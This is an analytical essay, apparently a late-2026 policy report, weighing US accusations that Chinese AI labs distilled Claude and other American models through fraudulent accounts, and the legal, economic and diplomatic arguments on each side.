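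The agencies also pointed out that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out whatever it spent on distilled data. This is a fair warning to anyone who took the figure as the full cost of building a frontier model, but DeepSeek had never presented it that way. When DeepSeek published the figure, it said the amount covered only the final training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

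Chinese writers have offered two reasons to think that distillation mattered little. One, from writers at Fudan, is that Claude's answers do not reveal how to design a network. That is true, but while a good design makes a model cheaper to run and quicker to learn, the training data largely determines what it learns. DeepSeek could have designed an excellent network itself and then used Claude's answers to help train it.

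The commerce ministry's argument that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly to have been copied is weaker, because a company already collecting answers from one model seems to lose very little time in switching to a better one. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so the speed of the switch doesn't prove distillation.

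### R1 and the paper in Nature

DeepSeek's paper on R1 is the best evidence on the Chinese side, because it describes a way of teaching a model to reason without a stronger model as its teacher. DeepSeek's engineers gave their V3 model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model made many attempts at each problem, and a method called reinforcement learning made it more likely to use the approaches that had led to correct answers. An experimental version called R1-Zero learned this way without first seeing any examples of reasoning to imitate. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 78% during training.

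When the journal's reviewers asked about OpenAI, DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the underlying model had been trained on AI-written text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, the reviewer whom Liang and Hu cited, told Nature's reporters that he could not be completely sure R1 had not copied OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories had reproduced much of the method, which suggested to him that DeepSeek had not needed them.

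That is a reasonable inference about what DeepSeek needed, but it doesn't establish what DeepSeek did, since a company can take a shortcut it doesn't need. Peer reviewers read the manuscript and the authors' replies, and don't normally inspect the company's servers. The released R1 had also trained on written examples, unlike R1-Zero, so the cleaner experiment doesn't show where all of R1's data came from.

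Mahmood drew the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek's publications. He told the House committee that DeepSeek had created R1 through the first highly publicised distillation attack, and noted that a DeepSeek paper described using external data to improve the model. External data could have come from many sources besides OpenAI, so his case is no more conclusive than DeepSeek's. But R1-Zero showed that a Chinese laboratory could produce strong reasoning by its own methods, and an American account of Chinese progress is incomplete without that result.

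### Lambert's estimate

Lambert tried to quantify the benefit as soon as Anthropic made its accusation in February. He had worked on Olmo 3, an American open model trained partly on synthetic data, so he knew roughly how much such data a developer can use. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimated very different benefits for the three companies.

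Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, and guessed that a small team had collected them without most of the company knowing. If each of MiniMax's and Moonshot's exchanges contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two companies had collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, with MiniMax collecting most of them. By comparison, one of the datasets used to train Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Lambert concluded that this much data could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training.

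He still didn't think that distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' abilities. One reason was that researchers have often found that data from a particular teacher model makes the student model worse, and working out how to use such data is a research problem in itself. Also, a company that has no good method for teaching some skill can gain a great deal by copying a model that has it, but will gain much less where its own training already works.

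Lambert's other reason was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Generating those attempts uses most of the computing power, and Claude's attempts can't replace them. The best models depend heavily on this stage, and he thought the Chinese companies had excellent systems for it despite their shortage of chips.

Anthropic's reports suggest this barrier is lower than it sounds. A model in reinforcement learning also needs tasks to attempt and something to judge the results, and Claude can supply both. Anthropic wrote in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers. In September it said that Alibaba had used Claude to help build practice environments for its models, and that Zhipu had used it to write tasks and judge outputs. The companies still had to run the attempts on their own chips, but Claude could provide some of the expertise needed to set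 up and judge them.

The September counts are also too large to fit Lambert's view of DeepSeek's distillation as a small experiment. By those counts, DeepSeek's July campaign involved over 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, about 80 times what Anthropic had reported in February. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, that would be 120 to 300 billion tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. These are crude upper limits, because the companies may have saved only some of the exchanges or used many of them for tasks such as cleaning data. DeepSeek's July campaign also came too late to have helped the V4 preview it released in April.

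Anthropic said that in its own research it had found significant gains from distillation using fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It gave no figures for those gains, though it is one of the few organisations that could measure them properly. It could train two copies of a model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and publish the difference in performance.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

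Kimi K3 is the only recent model about which the White House made a specific claim. When Moonshot released K3 in July, it said the model performed "competitively" with Fable 5, then the most advanced AI model widely available (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). The White House said Moonshot had reached that level by covertly distilling Fable. In September the security agencies listed Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot had allegedly distilled for K3 and its predecessor, K2.

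Anthropic, which runs Fable, did not confirm this claim in its September report, where one would most expect it to, and some details in the report are hard to reconcile with the claim. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, and that the vast majority went to Opus, a less capable model than Fable. It described the Chinese campaigns in general as aimed at Opus-class models. It said that only one distillation case had involved Fable or the more advanced Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it described was by Zhipu, which eventually gave up. The White House may have had other information, or Moonshot may have bought Fable's answers from a reseller.

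K3's test results don't settle the matter. K3 scored 57.1 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 59.9 for Fable 5 and 55.7 for Opus 4.8, according to codepointer in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Since K3 did slightly better than Opus 4.8, it can't simply be an inferior copy of Opus. But a distilled model can surpass the model it was distilled from if it also learns from other sources. Lambert gives an example from Anthropic, whose smaller Sonnet model was for a time ahead of Opus. He thinks this was largely due to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus.

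Codepointer attributes K3's success to engineering. The model has 2.78 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, and Moonshot developed its own version of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate different parts of a text. Moonshot could not have copied any of this from Claude's answers. It also had to find the chips to train the model, and training one that large is expensive however good the data is.

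The forum essay *On Kimi K3* takes a position between the two camps. It calls distillation from Claude, probably much of it from Fable, "clearly part of the story" but far from all of it. The essay's best evidence is that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. An extraordinary boost from Fable should have put K3 above that trend. But Chinese companies may have been distilling American models for years, in which case the trend already includes the benefit.

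If Moonshot was passing some requests to Claude, a tester who used K3 through Moonshot's own service might have been testing Claude without knowing it. Anthropic did not allege that this affected any benchmark. Moonshot has published K3's parameters, so testers can avoid the problem by running the model themselves.

### One factor or the main one

The people who spoke to Reuters in November disagreed about how much distillation explained China's overall progress. The American official considered it the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official had a policy to defend, and the other two may have wanted to protect the reputation of people they knew. AsiaOne's report includes no measurements from either side.

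A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay once for an American model's answer to a difficult question and train on it repeatedly. Lambert similarly calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power. On this view, its value depends partly on how scarce chips are in China, so it may matter more to a company that can't buy enough of them.

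EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that the disclosures by Anthropic and the agencies don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI overall. Anthropic's new safeguards may provide an accidental test. In October the company said that, in early results, they left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to harvest. If Chinese models keep closing the gap with American ones as fast as before, distillation from Claude probably wasn't the main reason for their progress. The result would need careful interpretation, because the companies could distill GPT, Gemini or an open-weight model instead, and the models they release over the next few months may still be trained on answers they collected before October.

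## Whether distillation is theft or common practice

Even if everything in Anthropic's reports is true, Beijing could answer that American developers do the same and that no law forbids it. China's Ministry of Commerce made both arguments in July, saying that the American accusations had "no legal backing" and "effectively amount to a double standard".

### The double standard

The strongest version of the hypocrisy charge is that the White House began to speak of theft only when Chinese companies trained on American models' answers. American companies had already trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking, and American developers had trained models on one another's answers. American startups had also built products on Chinese models.

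The examples behind this charge are mostly real, but they differ a good deal in what the developers did.

Stanford University's Alpaca is a clear case of distilling a closed American model. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (*Alpaca*, 2023) started with 175 examples written by people, used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more, and trained a small Meta model on the results. Generating the examples cost less than $500, and training the model cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the student authors preferred Alpaca's responses 90 times and those of OpenAI's model 89 times. The team published its method. It prohibited commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms barred using its model to develop competitors.

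According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the model's developers collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT, so they did not need to query ChatGPT themselves for training data. They limited their online demonstration to non-commercial use and said that OpenAI's terms applied to it. Their approach somewhat resembles SenseTime's alleged purchase of transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, as described by Anthropic, although SenseTime is a company and ShareGPT's users had chosen to share their conversations.

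Elon Musk's company xAI is a much better example for Beijing. At the Musk v. Altman trial, Musk acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies" (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). xAI competes with OpenAI for customers, so nobody can excuse this as academic research. The April memo covered only foreign entities, so it didn't apply to xAI. However, the remarks that Sokhansanj quotes don't show how xAI got the OpenAI models' answers or whether it disguised its accounts.

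The commerce ministry claimed that many American companies distil Chinese models, but it didn't name any. Variant's *License to Distill* says that one American company, Thinking Machines, distilled open Chinese models for its Inkling model. Variant is an investment firm that wants distillation to remain lawful, because it fears that a few companies will otherwise control the best AI. This single example doesn't show that many companies distil Chinese models, and the Chinese developers had published those models for others to use.

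Cursor's Composer 2 is the weakest example, because Cursor built it directly on Kimi K2.5 rather than distilling that model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through another company's platform under an "authorized commercial partnership".

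Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reported, and that omission was questionable. A customer in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* quoted a clause from Kimi's licence that requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display Kimi's name prominently. If Cursor was above either limit and had no separate arrangement with Moonshot, it may have broken the licence. That would be a fair parallel to the American complaint about broken terms, but it has nothing to do with distillation.

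The pirated books are a more serious embarrassment for Anthropic. It downloaded about seven million from "shadow libraries", according to the lawsuit that Fudan University describes. Fortune (2026) put the settlement at $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works. Judge William Alsup gave it preliminary approval in September 2025, and final approval was still pending that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025). When Anthropic made its accusation, Musk asked how the Chinese companies dared to steal what Anthropic had stolen from human programmers.

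But Alsup's ruling also helps the American side. He accepted that training on books could be fair use, which copyright law permits without the owner's consent, but he objected to how Anthropic had obtained many of them. Fortune (2025) quotes him as writing that it had "no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library". So he treated learning from the books and acquiring them as separate questions. Kratsios makes much the same distinction when he accepts distillation but objects to secret accounts. The case shows that Anthropic behaved badly in obtaining its own training data, but not that its complaint is wrong.

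### The American reply

American officials and companies reply that they object to the fraudulent accounts, the violations of terms of service and the scale, not to distillation itself. This is a good answer to the examples of Composer 2 and Inkling, and a fairly good one to the two academic models.

Scale is the least convincing part of the reply. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are only about three times the number of examples used to train Stanford's Alpaca, although Anthropic's other counts run to millions. DeepSeek's alleged campaign differs from Stanford's work mainly in that it used fraudulent accounts and served a commercial developer.

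Anthropic has also objected to distillation more broadly, saying in an AP story carried by Newsday that it becomes a problem when competitors use it to acquire abilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". That objection would apply equally to a competitor who signed up honestly and paid for every answer. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) reports that all the major AI companies have now declared that using their models to train competitors violates their terms.

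If Washington enforced that broad rule only against Chinese companies, Beijing would be right to call it a double standard. Beijing would have much less reason to complain if Washington pursued anyone who used false accounts or evaded bans, including American companies.

| Case | Source of the material | How the developer got it | Owner's position | Distillation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | Paid queries | Forbade competing models | Yes |
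| Vicuna | ChatGPT | Conversations that users had posted | Forbade competing models | Yes |
| xAI | OpenAI's models | Unclear | Restricts competing models | Yes, according to Musk |
| Inkling | Open Chinese models | Published models | Offered for others to use | Yes |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Published parameters, through a partner | Approved | No |
| Campaigns that Anthropic alleges | Claude | Fraudulent accounts and resellers | Forbade it | Yes |

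Composer 2 reuses a model under licence. Chinese commentators defend the ordinary practice of distilling one's own model, or an open model within its licence. The American companies complain about people who query a closed model in breach of its owner's terms. Among the American examples, only Alpaca, Vicuna and xAI come close to that, and no one has shown that any of them used false accounts.

### Contract

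The law on distillation is mostly unsettled. Jyh-An Lee of the Chinese University of Hong Kong writes that the legal stakes "turn on how the teacher model was accessed" and on the limits on access (Lee, 2026, *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*). The discussion below covers American law, since the complaining companies are American and the commerce ministry cited no law of its own.

A company that sues over its terms of service has to show that the distiller agreed to the terms, broke them and caused damage. Agreement is usually easy to show, because customers click to accept the terms when they sign up and American courts routinely enforce such contracts. Breach also looks easy to show if Anthropic's records are accurate. Its terms forbid customers to train competing models, and its consumer terms also require accurate account information.

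Damage is harder to prove. In 2024 a federal court in California dismissed a contract claim by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had scraped its posts. The court accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data. But the only loss X had properly described came from the copying and sale of posts, and the court held that federal copyright law displaced contract claims for that kind of loss.

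A distiller could make the same argument against the ban on training competitors, because Anthropic gives its customers whatever rights exist in Claude's answers and then tries to restrict what they do with the answers. But courts have usually upheld contracts against this argument, and Variant thinks that a paid service has a better case than a free website. It also thinks that rules about accounts and access are easier to defend than the ban on training, because they concern how customers behave rather than what they copy.

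Anthropic has argued the other side of this question. When Reddit sued it for allegedly scraping the site in breach of its user agreement, Anthropic replied that Reddit's claims were in substance copyright claims. A federal judge rejected that argument in March 2026 and sent the case back to a state court, where Anthropic raised it again. Beijing would do better to cite this case than Cursor's, because it involves an American AI company, training data and another company's terms.

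The commerce ministry's complaint that American companies' terms are unfair also has a little support in American law. In 2024 a federal judge allowed an antitrust suit to proceed against LinkedIn, which had allegedly given companies access to its data only if they promised not to compete with it. A distiller challenging Anthropic's terms on this basis would have to show that the terms harm competition in general, which would be difficult while customers can easily switch to another company's model.

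Anthropic's terms are also harder to enforce in China because many people there reach Claude through resellers, and a contract binds only those who agree to it. Anthropic could sue a reseller that broke its terms, but a company that only bought the answers may never have agreed to those terms. To hold that company responsible, Anthropic would have to prove that it had acted together with the reseller.

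Variant, writing in about August 2026, cited no ruling on whether a model's owner can enforce a ban on training competitors.

### Copyright

To bring a copyright claim, the claimant must own the copyright in something the distiller copied. The distiller copies only the model's answers, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that American courts have not recognised copyright in works without a human author. Under Anthropic's terms, any copyright in Claude's answers would probably belong to the customer. Anthropic might try to claim copyright in the model's parameters, but the distiller never sees them.

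American courts have also been fairly tolerant of companies that study a competitor's product. In *Sega v. Accolade*, an appeals court held that a company could copy a program to take it apart if it had no other way to learn how the unprotected parts worked. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* argues that distillation fits this tradition because the distiller studies how a model behaves and does not copy its code.

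There is a decent argument against extending that tolerance. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026), which is about software in general, points out that the law has long relied on reverse engineering being slow and expensive. Wine, which lets Windows programs run on other systems, took 15 years to reach its first stable version, and that delay gave Microsoft time to earn back its investment. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca by distillation for less than $600, so a judge who cared about the delay might be less forgiving of distillation.

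A federal court ruling from February 2025 supports that view. It rejected the fair-use defence of ROSS Intelligence, a startup that had copied summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. Unlike a model's answers, however, those summaries were written by people, so copyright protected them, and an appeal was still undecided in August 2026. Anthropic also has good reason not to argue for a narrow reading of fair use, because it needs a broad one to defend itself against authors. Sokhansanj rules out a copyright claim altogether, and Fudan's writers noted in May that there was no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's data infringes intellectual property.

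### Trade secrets

Trade secret law is the closest legal fit for Washington's use of the word "theft", because Congress has made stealing trade secrets a crime. To win a trade secret claim, Anthropic would have to identify information that was valuable because it was secret, and show that it had taken reasonable steps to protect that information and that the distiller had obtained it by improper means.

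Using fraudulent accounts might meet the last requirement, improper means, since the statute's list of such means includes misrepresentation. But the statute treats reverse engineering as proper. According to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a competitor who pays for access and studies the answers closely resembles someone who buys a product and takes it apart.

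It is also hard to say what the secret is. The parameters and training methods are secret, but the distiller gets only the model's answers, which any customer can have. One theory in the Beck Reed Riden article is that the secret is the sum of what the model learned in its expensive training. On this view, millions of answers might reveal a good deal of the secret, even though one reveals almost nothing.

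The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court held in 2020 that collecting millions of life insurance quotes with a bot could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Variant thinks this might help Anthropic. Sokhansanj doubts it, because that case involved a proprietary database and allegedly copied code.

Sokhansanj would take a trade secret claim more seriously if distillers had obtained reasoning that a model normally hides from customers, but had seen no evidence of this as of July. Two months later, Anthropic said that Zhipu had collected reasoning from Claude. This might strengthen a claim if ordinary customers could not see that reasoning.

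Sarah Tishler, a trade secret litigator, told *The New York Times* that it was "not clear" whether distillation is illegal. The courts had not explicitly decided whether it violates the main federal trade secrets statute, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Sokhansanj mentions one suit alleging that jailbreaking was misappropriation, but the parties settled before a judge considered the merits.

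### Unauthorised access to computers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. Since the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, a person who misuses legitimate access generally does not violate the act. An ordinary customer who trains a competing model on Claude's answers may therefore break a contract without breaking this law. A company that sues under the act also has to show a loss of at least $5,000, and courts disagree about which losses count.

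Someone who returns after a ban is in a worse legal position. According to Variant, courts in scraping cases have accepted that a user is unauthorised if they come back through a fake account after a company has revoked their access. Sokhansanj cites a criminal case, *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who took records from a public website by entering other people's credentials.

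OpenAI may have a claim of this kind against DeepSeek. CSIS's *Protecting Our Edge* says that in late 2024 Microsoft's researchers reportedly noticed unusual data extraction through OpenAI accounts believed to be linked to DeepSeek, and that OpenAI blocked the accounts. In February 2026 OpenAI said people at DeepSeek had found ways around its restrictions. If OpenAI could prove that both happened and that DeepSeek was behind them, it would have a fairly strong argument that DeepSeek knew it was unwelcome and came back anyway.

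It is less clear whether a Chinese company would break this law if it only hid its location and no American company had ever banned it. Neither Variant nor Sokhansanj cites a case in which a court applied the law to distillation.

### "Theft" and "no legal basis"

Washington goes further than American courts have when it calls distillation theft. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, writes that Chinese companies are stealing the "proprietary capabilities" of American models. But copyright does not protect a model's ability to write good code, and no court has held that collecting its answers amounts to taking a trade secret. Sokhansanj adds that if every breach of a company's terms counts as theft, the word has no obvious limit. Breach of contract, fraud and unauthorised access better describe what Anthropic alleges.

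Beijing also overstates its case when it says that the accusations have no legal basis. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it has a good contract claim against anyone who opened false accounts, and perhaps a claim under the hacking law. The commerce ministry's position is easier to defend if it meant only the charge of "stealing American IP", the phrase it quoted in July, because intellectual property is the weakest part of the American case. But the July statement did not mention false accounts, the strongest part of that case.

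The double standard doesn't support the ministry's legal argument either. If xAI broke OpenAI's terms, OpenAI has a complaint against both xAI and DeepSeek.

A Reuters story published by AsiaOne in mid-November says flatly that distillation "is not illegal". The technique itself is legal, as photocopying is, but whether a particular company acted lawfully depends on what it copied and how it gained access.

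### What would settle it

A court ruling would be the obvious way to settle the legal question, but there may not be one for a long time. Variant describes American claims against Chinese companies as "a right without a remedy", because a company that won in California could rarely collect anything in China. If the Chinese company didn't defend itself in court, the judgment would do little to clarify the law. A suit against an American startup or reseller is more plausible. It could establish whether a model's owner may forbid customers to train competing models, though it wouldn't show who was behind the accounts that Anthropic traced to China.

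Congress could instead define the offence. The House bill on model theft would do so for foreign companies, but Beijing is unlikely to accept a definition that exempts American ones. Sokhansanj wants the government to focus on false identities and evasion of access controls, without giving companies new property rights in their models' answers. Such a law could cover xAI and Moonshot equally, and it would remove much of the basis for the charge of hypocrisy. It would still depend on catching violators. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* shows in a simple economic model that a large enough penalty can always deter distillation if it is reliably detected.

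The two governments might also agree on a definition of misconduct in distillation. Chinese officials reportedly said in Chengdu that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, and the American side accepts that some distillation is legitimate. They could start by treating the use of false accounts and the evasion of bans as misconduct, whoever is responsible. Moonshot, which disputes the White House's account of how it built Kimi K3, would benefit from a rule that companies must respect one another's terms, because its own licence for K3 requires companies that sell access to models to negotiate a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million a year.

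The two governments would find it harder to agree about a customer who signs up honestly, pays for the answers and uses them to train a competing model. Anthropic's terms forbid this, but China's commerce ministry calls distillation common practice. Washington would have to decide whether it objects when an American company does the same.

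## Whether American measures amount to suppression

In April Guo demanded that Washington stop *keji eya*, the containment and suppression of Chinese science and technology. By early December 2026 American officials had threatened several times to punish Chinese companies for distillation, but there was no clear case of them doing so. Over the same months the United States made it harder for Chinese AI developers to use advanced American chips, including those nobody had accused of anything. Beijing's complaint therefore fits American chip policy much better than it fits the measures against distillation.

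### Threats and acts

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 15 | House bill on model theft, H.R. 8283 | Public list of offenders, possible blacklisting and asset freezes | A bill, through committee on April 22 |
| April 24 | State Department cable | Diplomats to warn other governments; separate protest to Beijing | Binds only American diplomats |
| July | Bessent's warning | Sanctions and Entity List "on the table" | A threat |
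| September 8 | Joint security advisory | Accuses Chinese AI companies by name | No penalty |
| October 19 | Order on DeepSeek | No purchases by federal civilian agencies; existing products to go | Imposed |
| October 19 | Sanctions on five Chinese companies | Penalties for alleged theft of trade secrets | Imposed; no reported link to distillation |
| November 19 | Commerce Department chip rule | Licences for Chinese use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres | In force; not limited to distillers |

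The State Department wanted the April cable to warn other governments about using models distilled from American ones. Satter quotes a second purpose, to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach by the U.S. government". Beijing was to receive a separate demarche, or formal diplomatic protest. The cable restricted nobody, though DeepSeek could lose some foreign customers if other governments took the warning seriously. Uren, who wanted tougher action, mocked the cable as a strongly worded letter.

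Bessent made a more serious threat in July, writing on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" if Chinese firms carried out covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. American suppliers need a licence to send goods or technology to a company on the Entity List. Axios reports that the administration had previously considered listing Chinese AI laboratories over the risks of open-source models. If Washington lists one of them over distillation, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether distillation was the real reason.

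In June, American officials reportedly held off adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, apparently to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. According to China Daily's *China urges US to stop weaponizing trade and tech issues* (2026), the foreign ministry's Lin Jian responded by accusing Washington of abusing the list to suppress Chinese companies. The timing was odd because Washington had just held off expanding the list, but Lin spoke generally and may have meant companies already on it.

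The September advisory imposed no penalty either. Its main practical effect was to give government backing to accusations against particular companies, which could be a step toward listing them. The newsletter writer Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that no listing had followed as of mid-October.

The United States imposed two measures on October 19. China Daily's *US should not politicize tech, say experts* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security barred federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and ordered them to remove any they already had. The United States also sanctioned five Chinese companies for allegedly stealing trade secrets.

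Neither measure was clearly a punishment for distillation. China Daily does not connect the sanctions with AI models, and many governments had already kept DeepSeek off official systems over data privacy. The order also leaves American businesses free to use DeepSeek's models.

China's commerce ministry protested both measures the next day. It said Chinese AI companies had consistently obeyed the laws of the countries where they operate, a broader assurance than it had given in July or September. The assurance contradicts Anthropic's account less than it seems to, because a company can break a contract without breaking a law.

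The chip rule of November 19 matters most because it restricts Chinese developers equally, whether or not they have ever queried Claude. For years Chinese companies have been able to rent Nvidia processors in foreign data centres without importing them. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the rule now requires licences and aims to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of that computing power.

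### What the House bill would do

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would penalize distillation itself. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, with support from both parties (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, as Bill Huizenga introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the State Department 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. The department would publish the names of recent attackers. Officials from several agencies would then vote on adding companies to the Entity List, and the president could freeze the American assets of any entity the department had identified.

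The president would not have to freeze any assets, and the officials could vote against adding a company to the Entity List. That vote would cover only attacks made after the first assessment was complete. A company that stopped its attacks by then could avoid being listed, although the president could still freeze its assets over earlier attacks.

The bill's definition of an attack is broader than Kratsios's description of secret, industrial-scale campaigns. It sets no minimum scale and does not require a false account. A foreign company that signed up honestly, paid for every answer and used the answers to train a competing model would count as an attacker if the owner's terms specifically forbade such training. Training that follows the owner's terms is exempt, and the bill calls it "a legitimate research method".

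Huizenga's bill also covers businesses that sell access. It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign business that knowingly supplies accounts to get people in China around an American company's location rules. The customers do not have to be distilling anything, so a Chinese reseller that sold accounts to students wanting help with their essays could have its American assets frozen. The bill exempts services that only disguise a user's location to allow free expression, which should protect ordinary VPN providers.

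In June Huizenga tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, H.R. 8800, by amending the House Rules Committee print used as its text. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) kept both definitions but assigned the assessment and the public list to the Commerce Department, which already maintains the Entity List. It is unclear whether the House accepted the amendment. The two chambers were still reconciling their versions of the bill on October 6, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

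### The case for Beijing's charge

Beijing can point to a long series of restrictions. The United States began limiting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023 and January 2025. By April 2026, more than 1,000 Chinese firms were on American trade blacklists, according to The Next Web. The memo on distillation would have looked to someone in Beijing like preparation for more restrictions.

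Some of the House bill's supporters describe it similarly. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group allied with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed the bill partly because it "closes a loophole through which China circumvents AI chip export controls". By this reasoning, distillation helps Chinese developers make up for some of the computing power that the controls deny them. Reuters likewise reported, in a November story carried by the Deccan Chronicle, that distillation could undercut the chip curbs. If closing that loophole is an aim of the bill, stopping distillation serves a policy of keeping Chinese developers short of computing power as well as protecting Anthropic's property.

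The same group joined a coalition that asked Congress in June to include distillation measures and stronger chip controls in the defence bill. In a press release by FDD Action (2026), its government relations director, Alexandria Paolozzi Moore, said the Chinese Communist Party was closing the gap through "smuggling, remote cloud access, distillation attacks, and indigenous chip production". The last item is the most useful to Beijing, because smuggling breaks the law and distillation may break a contract, but making one's own chips takes nothing from anyone. Including chip production in the same list is an objection to Chinese progress itself.

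Moore does not speak for the government, but some members of Congress want similar things. *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Banks's website, reported in July that three chip-control bills were likely to join the Senate's defence bill. It described them as priorities for members of both parties who hope to "starve China of AI chips" and of the machines for making them, an aim close to the definition of *eya*.

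The Senate's defence bill would also ban ten Chinese companies' models from the Defense Department, according to Zhou. The ban would cover other models substantially derived from them, including by distillation. The ten include companies, such as Baidu and Tencent, that neither Anthropic nor the security agencies accused of distilling American models.

The November rule gives Beijing evidence of actual harm. People familiar with the companies told The Business Times that Moonshot AI expected to take a year or longer between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost its overseas computing power entirely. Z.AI, or Zhipu, had hoped to release its GLM-5.5 model by the end of 2026, but one person said the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Licences might soften these effects, and the sources may have had reasons to exaggerate. Still, a rule that makes a company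 wait months longer to build its next model holds back technological development, whatever the company has done.

### The case for Washington's reply

American officials can answer that the House bill would punish conduct, which a company can change. A company that has never broken the terms of a closed model would have little to fear, and one that stopped in time would at least escape the Entity List vote. Huizenga's bill covers only closed models, so Chinese developers could still download American open-weight models and train on them as the licences allow. The bill also applies to attackers from any foreign country.

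Washington has also acted less consistently than a government determined to hold China back probably would. In January the administration approved conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Uren complained that Kratsios's memo did not mention stronger chip controls, which he considers the government's most effective tool, and he suspected that the coming summit was the reason. In June officials spared DeepSeek.

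Z.AI's delays show why the two kinds of measure are best judged separately. GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, was already late before the chip rule could have had much effect. According to The Business Times, a person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI slowed a Chinese competitor by protecting their own services, which is hard to call suppression because companies are usually entitled to refuse to train their rivals. The chip rule may delay the model further, and it would apply to Z.AI even if the company did not distill Claude.

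The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the U.S. government and American companies as clamping down on Chinese developers at the same time. These efforts must look like one campaign to Beijing, especially since Anthropic has publicly argued for chip controls.

The American measures also leave less lawful access open than Washington's claim suggests. The House bill exempts training that the model's owner allows, but Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and forbids customers elsewhere to train competing models on its answers, so the exemption is of almost no use to a Chinese developer that wants to learn from Claude. However, these restrictions come from a private company, and the bill would add a government penalty for getting around them. The part on resellers goes further, because it could punish people for selling access to Chinese customers who want Claude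 for ordinary reasons.

Washington needs a different defence for the chip controls because they apply regardless of any misconduct. The usual one is military. Just Security warns that what Chinese laboratories learn from American models can pass to the Chinese armed forces, and the same concern applies to chips. This is a serious reason for restricting trade with a rival power, but it justifies suppressing Chinese AI more than it refutes Guo's charge that the United States is doing so.

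Bessent seemed comfortable describing AI as a race. ABC News reported that on the day of the September advisory he told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." If he was right, distillation leaves China permanently behind, and it is less clear why the United States needs to stop it.

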